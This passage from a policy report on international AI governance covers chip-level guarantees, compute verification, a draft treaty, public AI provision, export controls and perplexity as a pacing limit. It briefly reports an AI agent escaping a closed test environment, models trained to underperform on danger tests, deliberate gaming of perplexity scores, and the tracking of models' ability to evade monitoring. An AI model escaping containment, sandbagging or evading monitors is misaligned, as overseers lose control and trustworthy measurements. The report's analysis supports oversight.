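Some chips, including the H100, have a secure area that can sign a statement about which program ran. Ansari notes that this does not yet work across the hundreds or thousands of chips that train a leading model. It also requires both sides to trust the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding the need for that trust by recording evidence of everything that enters or leaves a cluster. Inspectors would still have to work out whether the recorded traffic matched what the owner had declared.

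### Building the rules into the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that could carry out many of these checks automatically.

1. The manufacturer seals an AI chip, its memory and a second "guarantee processor" inside a casing that detects attempts to open it.
2. Everything going into or out of the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can count operations, encrypt data and sign statements about the chip's work.
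3. The guarantee processors in many devices combine their records into a single statement, for example that a model's training used fewer than a certain number of operations. The statement does not have to give the exact number or describe the model.
4. If the parties want enforcement as well as records, the guarantee processor blocks any computation that breaks the agreed rules. A change to the rules needs signatures from whoever the parties have chosen, which could be the chip's owner alone or a group of states. Each device might have to install a signed update every three months or stop working.
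5. If someone tries to open the casing, the device erases its secret keys. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

Such a device would let a rival learn whether a state had complied and almost nothing more, which would remove much of the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect it could take several years to make one secure enough for use between states. Early versions could rely on existing security features, use custom network equipment as the guarantee processor for a whole server, and replace the special casing with seals and cameras.

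### A shared model that nobody can copy or take back

The proposed devices offer an alternative to both hosted access and handing over a model's weights. The supplier would encrypt a model so that only particular devices in the recipient's own data centres could unlock it. The recipient could send requests to the model and read its answers, but the weights would never leave the devices' casing in readable form, and any safeguards would stay in place. The supplier could not see the requests or switch the model off. Petrie and colleagues call this "irrevocable private black box access".

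The access is permanent only if the parties design the rules that way. If the devices need regular signed updates to keep working, a supplier whose signature is required can cut off access by refusing to sign. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore suggests that the devices always allow a basic set of computations, which could include running models the parties had already approved. Even then, the recipient would need new chips as its old ones wore out, and its access would cover only the models it already had.

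A technology-for-restraint bargain could suit both sides if permanent access covered only existing models. The leader could grant permanent use of one model at a time and hold back the next if the laggard resumed racing. The laggard would keep a useful service even if relations broke down, but it would still have reason to fear the leader's newer models. Its engineers would also learn little from a sealed model, so they could fall further behind, as with hosted access.

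The supplier runs a different risk, because a thief might need to break into only one device to steal the model, whereas a state that wanted to train a large model in secret would have to tamper with a great many. *International Security Applications* proposes taking apart one device in every thousand to look for tampering. This would have a 63% chance of finding at least one altered device if a factory had altered 1,000, but a 0.1% chance if it had altered only one. Sending devices to buyers at random would make it harder for a thief to obtain the altered one. Even so, sharing a valuable model in this way requires much better security than checking how many operations a rival has used.

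### Joint approval of large training runs

The devices could also give several states a say over new models. They would start a training run above an agreed size only with a licence signed by every state in a group, or by most of them. A lagging state could refuse to sign until the leader slowed down or agreed to share the result. This would protect the lagging state more than a minority vote in a joint project would, but the leader would have to give up much of its advantage. Ansari considers the idea speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and nobody has settled who would hold the keys or what would happen if a government did not reply.

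Hardware-enforced rules may be no safer than an agreement that only lets each side check on the other. If one state secretly finds a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules, and changing the rules requires its signature, it can refuse to sign and leave its rivals bound while it races ahead. Under an agreement based on checks alone, a state that discovers cheating can respond at once. For this reason, *International Security Applications* favours checks without enforcement, unless a few hours of cheating could be decisive.

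In that report's simple model, two rivals would keep such an agreement if they saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in a race, cheating first gave at most a 75% chance of winning, and winning were worth about 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power. If defeat and catastrophe are both worth nothing, these figures leave almost no margin, because cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01 times the present balance. If winning were worth twice the present balance, the chance of catastrophe would have to be at least 33% to deter cheating. The devices can shorten the time a cheat has to build a lead, but they cannot change how much a government wants to win.

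### Whether rivals could trust the devices

A government with skilled engineers and plenty of time might be able to break into any casing. Researchers have repeatedly broken the secure areas of ordinary computer processors, and a country that owns a device can study it in private. Ansari therefore recommends aiming for devices that reveal tampering, as the seals in nuclear safeguards do, and combining them with inspections. That would work for checking on training, since other states could respond once they found a broken seal, but it would not protect a shared model, because the thief might already have the weights by the time anyone found the broken seal.

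The recipient would also have to trust the manufacturer. China could suspect that an American AI chip contained a hidden switch, as Pakistani officials suspected of American nuclear locks. Even a published design might contain a deliberate weakness that reviewers missed, as some people suspect of two American encryption standards. *International Security Applications* suggests that rivals could design the devices together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Each side could also make the casings for the other's chips, so neither would have a reason to leave a weakness.

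Even if the hardware worked perfectly, it could not tell whether someone who asks a model to find flaws in software wants to repair them or exploit them. It would also need a reliable test for danger to stop training when a model became dangerous. Developers can train a model to do badly on such tests, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult unsolved problem.

The devices would also take years to become common. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counters of this kind, and that it would take another four years to get enough of them into use. If the companies started now, enough would be in use between 2032 and 2034. Until then, any agreement would have to deal with the millions of chips already sold.

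### What inspectors would count under a draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted an agreement that would begin with existing chips. It would stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, under the leadership of the United States and China. People could continue to use current AI, and the members could offer reluctant countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Inspectors would have to keep track of four things:

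- **Existing chips.** Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Governments would look for undeclared chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.
- **New chips.** Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips, three companies make the memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for producing them.
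- **Training operations.** The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would have covered it.
- **Research.** The agreement would restrict work on better training methods, and inspectors would interview researchers to find out whether anyone was doing it in secret.

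The limit of 16 chips makes sense given the limits on training. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's top speed, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach the level that requires approval and about five years to reach the level that is banned. The table shows how much sooner a larger hidden cluster would reach both levels.

| Hidden chips (in H100s) | What an outsider might notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
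|---|---|---|
| 100 | A container with ordinary cooling units | 9 or 10 months |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital | 1 month |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers on a small building | 3 days |

A cluster too small for satellites to recognise could therefore break the ban within a month, so inspectors would have to rely much more on sales records and informants than on satellite images. A higher limit would be easier to enforce. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ban at 10²⁷ operations, which 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach. Scher and colleagues chose a lower figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

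Verification under the draft agreement could still expose secrets, because inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, including any used by armed forces. As a last resort, a state could switch off its chips and let inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. This would reveal much less about the owner's work, but the state would lose the use of the chips. Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though they acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

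### What may soon be impossible to check

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. Barnett also helped write the draft agreement and, like its other authors, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The argument about what governments could still verify does not depend on that view, because a government that wanted only to slow AI development, or to make a rival follow safety rules, would need much of the same monitoring.

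Four of the 15 developments, such as a government's refusal to admit inspectors, look reversible. Five, including the discovery of better training methods, would be almost impossible to undo. Estimates of how much such methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 each year. After two years, a job that now takes 1,000 chips running for a month would need about 110 chips at the low estimate and only one at the high estimate. Developers are also learning to train one model across many small sites, so cheating might not require a large cluster.

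Training a dangerous model would be just as hard to reverse. A promise to delete a model is much harder to verify than a promise not to train it. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the model takes only a few, so once it existed, inspectors would have to watch far smaller sites. The owner also could not prove that it had deleted the model, because training leaves copies on many machines and the weights of even the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

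This limits what states can safely share if they also want to keep restraint possible. Published weights give everyone lasting access, even if the model later turns out to be dangerous. Selling chips widely also makes buyers more independent of the supplier, but it leaves more chips for inspectors to find. Barnett advises governments to limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and offer them remote access to large data centres instead. Inspectors could then track the chips, but the buyers would again depend on a service that the supplier could cut off. Sealed devices could in principle give buyers lasting access without making the chips harder to monitor, but they are unlikely to be widespread before the 2030s.

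## Public and international AI provision as it exists

Sealed devices are still years away, so countries that share AI in 2026 use simpler methods. They publish models, lend computing power, train foreign specialists or sell complete AI systems. Most of this provision helps countries that do not expect to lead in AI, and the United States and China provide very little to each other.

### A public model and the service that runs it

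Switzerland has built a language model, Apertus, largely with public money. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it in September 2025 with the national supercomputing centre. EPFL's *Apertus* reports that the centre gave the project more than 10 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). The telephone company Swisscom and the board that oversees the federal universities also helped pay for it. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* contrasts Apertus with OLMo, an equally open series of models from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in the United States. The institute relies on Google and Nvidia for computing power and is not under public control.

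The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, so it would have banned this modest public model along with the most advanced ones.

Anyone can download Apertus, but most people lack the hardware to run it. The Public AI Inference Utility, which opened at the same time as Apertus, runs the model for them. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* lists the donors of computing power for the first month, including Amazon's cloud business (AWS), the Swiss supercomputing centre and public bodies in Singapore and Australia. Together they gave 115,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 160 chips running all month. Public AI counted more than 15,000 users in the first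 week, and AWS (2026) reports that the service had thousands of users a day by June 2026.

The service is free to use through the AI platform Hugging Face. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* says donated computing time and advertising cover the cost for now, and that the organisers hope governments will eventually provide stable funding. They also plan to charge for premium features.

The Utility is meant to make countries more independent, but it relies heavily on Amazon, an American company. *Behind the scenes* (Jourdan, 2026) describes how Amazon's engineers helped the organisers work out how many clusters they needed. The Utility uses Amazon's data centre in Zurich to keep data in Switzerland, but Amazon could still withdraw its support, or the US government could order it to. Users would then lose the service, but another host could run the same model because its weights are published.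 The smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, works on ordinary Intel processors.

### How far public computing power is from the frontier

The European Union and its member states jointly pay for the EuroHPC supercomputers. Researchers, start-ups and small companies can apply for time on them, often for free. The seven planned gigafactories would be much larger. When the European Commission first described such facilities in 2025, it expected each to have about 100,000 advanced chips.

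The United Nations has focused on building skills and raising money. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI capacity-building that China had proposed. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI to help developing countries pay for skills, data and computing power. The fund would rely on voluntary contributions, with a target of $3 billion. Renting one Nvidia B300 chip cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, the whole $3 billion would rent about 48,000 chips for a year.

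The table compares these resources with the 1.8 million chips Microsoft was reportedly aiming to have by the end of 2024 and the 20.2 million advanced chips that exist worldwide. The comparisons are rough because chips differ in age and power.

| Public resource | Size | Compared with Microsoft's 2024 target | Compared with the world's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time given to Apertus | 10 million GPU-hours | Under 6 hours' work | 30 minutes' work |
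| The Utility's first month | 115,000 GPU-hours | 4 minutes' work | 20 seconds' work |
| EuroHPC in 2024 | 32,000 chips | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| UN fund, if it spent everything on a year's rental | 48,000 chips | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Seven gigafactories, if each has 100,000 chips | 700,000 chips | 39% | 3.5% |

Even the unbuilt gigafactories would together hold well under half of what one company wanted two years ago. Public AI calls Apertus one of the most powerful multilingual models that a public institution has released, but the strongest models come from companies.

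This gap limits how much public provision can reduce the harm of being behind. A public model that can translate documents and answer citizens' questions is useful to a small country, but it does little for a government that fears a rival's most advanced system.

### Rival offers from China and the United States

China now has its own international body for AI, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, signed its founding agreement in July 2026. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, presents it as a step towards making AI an international public good. The organization is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29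 founding nations* (2026), although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

At the conference that followed, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries a total of 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. China cannot take back the skills people learn on these courses, but trained engineers still need models and chips to use them.

Under the United States' AI export programme, groups of companies offer complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications for sale, and the government promotes them abroad. By July 2026 the programme had received 78 applications, three times as many as officials had expected. David Fogel, a Commerce Department official, said, "This is a race America has to win," according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November the department chose the first 33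 packages, and from the end of that month companies could apply for help with specific foreign deals, according to the Chinese news service 财联社's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026).

These are commercial sales, and the programme may add little to what companies would have sold anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (*It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, 2026) want the administration to use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue regardless. A buyer keeps the chips it buys, but it will probably need American companies for repairs and for newer models and hardware.

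Both governments are competing for the same customers, much as the United States built Intelsat partly to win over developing countries. This competition helps the customers, because a country that can turn to China if the United States cuts it off, or the reverse, has less to fear from either. But as in Miller's nuclear cases, a second supplier weakens the first one's leverage, making it harder for the first to attach conditions such as limits on military use.

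### Models that anyone can download

Chinese companies provide the world with more capable AI than any public body does. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI have all published the weights of strong models. These trail the best closed models by some months, possibly up to nine according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

The case for these models is that they free other countries from dependence. A ministry can run one on its own machines, adapt it to the national language and keep its data at home, and no foreign government can switch it off. This lets a country with no leading AI company stay within a year of the frontier without paying for training.

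The ministry still needs hardware. A model with 750 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills the memory of ten H100 chips, which would have cost roughly $300,000 in 2025. One with 3 trillion parameters fills 38 chips, at about $1.2 million. Each sum buys one working copy, and serving millions of people would take many copies. The country also depends on Chinese companies to keep publishing new models, because a downloaded model does not improve by itself.

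The argument against releasing weights is that attackers gain the same freedom. A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. Once someone has the weights, they can retrain the model to stop refusing, and nobody else sees what they ask it. Ten chips are fewer than the 16 that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites, so even that strict treaty would not reliably alert inspectors to a determined group.

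Defenders can use published models too, and they have a head start if closed models find a weakness first. The danger then depends on whether people can repair their systems in the months before a downloadable model finds the same weakness. That might be possible for a flaw in one program, which the maker can fix with an update, but it would be much harder to replace something built into millions of machines.

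Neither argument gives much reason to expect less racing between the United States and China. Here the country that is behind does the sharing and asks for no restraint in return, unlike in Stafford and Trager's bargain. The United States already has better models, so it gains little reassurance from a free Chinese one. A strong release may instead convince American officials that China is close behind.

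### How the United States cut off rented chips

For several years, American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips but did not stop them from renting Nvidia chips in data centres in other countries. On 19 November 2026, a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of that gap. BIS (2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

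*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a supplier now needs a licence if its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The bureau skipped the usual period for public comment (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026), but companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain licences.

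The rule could slow releases by two Chinese developers. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the company normally leaves six months between major models. They expect that gap to grow to a year or more if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI had hoped to finish and release a model of about 3 trillion parameters by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay it until at least the first quarter of 2027.

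Z.AI was already late before the rule took effect, partly because of safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing this, and one of the people who spoke to The Business Times said their safeguards had delayed Z.AI's model. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as caught between the American government and their American competitors.

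Chinese developers are still competing. Four days after the rule took effect, Z.AI released a smaller model, with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese developers are using distillation more widely, which could weaken the chip controls. Some Asian data centres began looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones.

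Distillation also complicates the security case for hosted access, because a rival that collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train much of that model's ability into its own. A leader that shares access with a rival would have to accept some copying or limit what the rival could ask, and those limits would make the access less valuable.

Chinese companies bought their access commercially, with no promise that it would last, but their experience still matters for any offer of shared provision. Other governments have now seen the United States withdraw a service from its main rival within days on national security grounds. A Chinese official weighing an offer of guaranteed AI access would probably ask what would stop Washington from doing it again. A treaty might help, but the official would have good reason to prefer Chinese chips.

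The rule also affects friendlier countries. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences because the commerce secretary judged that chips sold there were more likely than normal to be diverted. Buyers with American headquarters are largely exempt. An American cloud company in Singapore can therefore get chips more easily than a Singaporean public laboratory, which pushes the country towards renting from Americans. Indonesia and Brazil had joined China's new organisation four months earlier. The licences give them another reason to keep a second supplier, although the stated reason for the rule is smuggling, not their membership.

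### Holding back a danger and sharing the cure

Anthropic and OpenAI have each discovered, through tests of AI models they have not released, that part of the cryptography securing the internet is weaker than experts had believed. The two American companies said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that they had reported the weaknesses to the American government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026).

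A fix already existed in post-quantum cryptography, a set of standards designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It uses different mathematics, so it does not have the same weaknesses. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of American national security systems to switch at once, and eight large technology companies urged everyone else to follow. American authorities said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

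*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the announcements confused people. Two days before the NSA's notice, Anthropic had published an unrelated attack on some of the mathematics behind the new standards. That attack is theoretical and would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. But within one week the public heard that AI had found problems in both the old cryptography and the mathematics of its replacement, and the price of bitcoin plunged.

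Knowledge of the weaknesses is uneven. The head of Cloudflare, which protects many websites, said that the company had received a briefing but could not give all the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects that comment with others, including a report that British officials had confirmed the discovery. The rest of the world, including China, knows only that a weakness exists and how to avoid it. Cloudflare's head also advised people to assume that the problem affects RSA and elliptic curves, the two most common families of public-key cryptography, which helps both defenders deciding what to replace and attackers looking for the weakness.

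The day before the joint statement, the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser published an argument about such discoveries, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because defenders need time to respond. But she opposes slowing the research itself, since people trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

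The companies cite this argument in their defence and agree with its main points. They intend to keep testing their models' ability to break cryptography, and they note that laboratories outside the United States also do research. But Goldwasser's case for continuing rests on open inquiry and independent review, and outsiders cannot review a method they have not seen. The companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Independent researchers who test systems for weaknesses do much the same work as attackers, so these safeguards could leave most of the testing to the companies.

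If other laboratories can make the same discovery, secrecy will protect people only for a while. Suppose the companies found the weaknesses in October 2026 and a downloadable model could find them too nine months later. Everyone would then have until July 2027 to switch. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of that year, which would leave them little spare time, and many organisations will take longer. The companies have not said exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders cannot work out the real deadline.

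Withholding the dates also makes it harder for competitors to judge how advanced the unreleased AI models are, which could reduce the racing that Ding's model predicts after a safety warning. This warning revealed that two American companies had AI models that could find flaws generations of experts had missed, but it disclosed less than a full account would have.

The episode resembles the American decision to describe nuclear locks to the Soviet Union. The new standards are safe to share, because adopting them does not teach anyone how to attack the old ones. But a lock on a Soviet missile made Americans safer, whereas American spies might prefer that China keep using cryptography they can break. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, and Chinese officials can reasonably suspect the United States of doing the same. By recommending the new standards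 publicly, the American government gave up some of this possible intelligence advantage. It kept the rest because, until other countries switch, it knows something about their security that they do not.

### Less dependence, but the same rivalry

Several of these arrangements have made small and medium-sized countries less dependent on any one supplier. A government seeking an AI service in 2026 can download a Swiss or Chinese model, use public computing facilities if it is in Europe, or seek competing offers from the United States and China. Countries are least dependent when they hold the model weights and have their own chips to run them, and most dependent when they rent both.

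These countries are still building despite their greater independence. The European Union could run Chinese models on modest hardware, but it plans to build seven gigafactories. It may distrust the models, want the jobs and profits, or expect the supply of free models to end. Distrust and concern about supply are security motives, and free downloads evidently do not satisfy them.

There is no public sign that any of this has slowed a military programme or a frontier project in the United States or China. Such a sign might be a government cancelling a project because it could use someone else's AI, or a company delaying a training run because its rival had agreed to share. The clearest recent cases of a frontier effort slowing down are the delays at Z.AI and perhaps Moonshot. These happened because the United States and its companies withheld technology, and a shortage of chips does not make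 a developer less eager to finish.

None of these programmes offered either superpower dependable access to the other's best AI in return for restraint, which is the arrangement the security argument relies on. Their failure to calm the rivalry is therefore weak evidence about whether such an offer would work. It does show that provision can grow for years and be useful to the countries that receive it while the two leading powers compete as before.

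## Common standards and shared measures of AI capability

Rivals that refuse to share models or chips may still agree on standards, which give away much less. Standards for AI could reduce fear in three ways. A common measure of capability would let each side see how capable the other's AI is. A common safety rule would keep careful developers from losing ground to careless ones. A common interface, meaning an agreed format for sending requests to a model, would let users change supplier if theirs cut them off.

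A common interface is the easiest of these to achieve. DeepSeek and many other suppliers already accept requests in a format that OpenAI introduced. A customer can often switch suppliers by changing a web address and the name of the model, though it may have to rework instructions it wrote for the old one. A country with several possible suppliers therefore has less reason to worry that one of them could revoke its access. A common interface does almost nothing to ease the rivalry between the United States and China, because neither would run its armed forces on the other's models, however easy it was to connect to them.

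Measures and safety rules are more relevant to military rivalry. A trusted measure could correct an exaggerated estimate of a rival's progress, like the one behind the American missile build-up. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, caution is irrational because accelerating gives an advantage, which a safety rule could remove. But both would have to cover military projects, which governments tend to leave out. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

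### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

In late 2026 American AI companies began to discuss a measure and a safety rule together. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the accord provides for internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and the government was considering giving it legal force. Basu (2026) summed up the terms less favourably as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

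On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, cautious companies fall behind. They say that OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models for a time in September because an AI agent had escaped from a closed test environment, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

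Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a test passage has four tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, 1.04, is the log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to that power, or 2.83. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

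Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, because pretraining, the first stage of training, consists of reducing it on enormous amounts of text. They then measure it on text the model has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures on 22 November. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

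In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that log-perplexity, measured for 13 models on text from OpenAI's own code, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one, so companies that want to set a limit at 0.70 have little time to negotiate.

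Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, admits that publishing the figures shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify it. But competitors may disagree about what the figures mean. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. On that reading, OpenAI improved suddenly because it was catching up, and it will not keep improving at that rate. A government that took the improvement for a lasting acceleration would have much more reason to hurry.

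### The case against relying on it

Comparing two companies' scores is difficult, partly because models divide text differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 20. If one splits the passage into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their log-perplexities (loss per token) are 1.0 and 0.8. That difference is more than twice the one OpenAI reports between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although neither model is better. OpenAI changed how it splits text after GPT-4, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the published figures do not correct for this. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would solve that problem, but the companies would still need a common test passage.

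Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, because each company uses its own data and units.

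Kaplan mainly objects that perplexity ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. The table shows some of the evidence, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) and by Lorica in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | General capability score |
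|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. OpenAI's pretraining scores also barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved enormously. A rival who watched only these scores would have concluded that OpenAI had stalled.

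A company could also make its score worse on purpose. Kaplan thinks it could do so at almost no cost and without weakening the model, for instance by adjusting how it trains the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite.

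Subtler tricks could work too. Suppose a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.5, and its developer then makes it give one correct token in every hundred a probability of 0.0001. Its log-perplexity rises from 0.69 to 0.78. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, that increase is slightly larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors would probably catch the worst cheating by reading the training code and data, and by retraining the model briefly to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. But some changes have innocent explanations, and it may be unclear whether a company is cheating.

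Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways people did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and flawed ones seem to have contributed to some recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would therefore track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

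The abilities most relevant to AI research would be harder to measure than loss, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming more difficult to test. Perplexity at least gives a definite number, and Larsen and colleagues support a limit on it despite its faults, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect companies to amend the standard as its gaps appear. Kaplan's evidence shows that perplexity is a poor way to tell who is ahead, but it is a weaker objection to using perplexity as one limit among several, because a company whose pretraining was limited would still lose one source of progress.

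### Whether governments could use the same yardstick

The proposal concerns companies that mostly share a government, courts and auditors. States have none of these in common, and a government could report a false score. To check the score, a foreign tester would have to run the model as it was before reinforcement learning on text that its developers had never seen. The tester would need either access to the weights or a trusted device that can run the test and reveal only the result.

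Secrecy can limit even cooperative inspections. Anthropic cooperated with METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which kinds of evidence were missing. This arrangement might satisfy people who already trust METR, but China and the United States would have little reason to accept conclusions from each other's evaluators without seeing the evidence.

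Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three other possible shared measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. Governments could adapt the compute measure most easily, because inspectors can count chips and see some signs of what the chips are doing. The other two depend mainly on a developer's internal records. None of them shows how useful a country's AI would be in a war, which also depends on the country's weapons and data and on how well its armed forces use AI.

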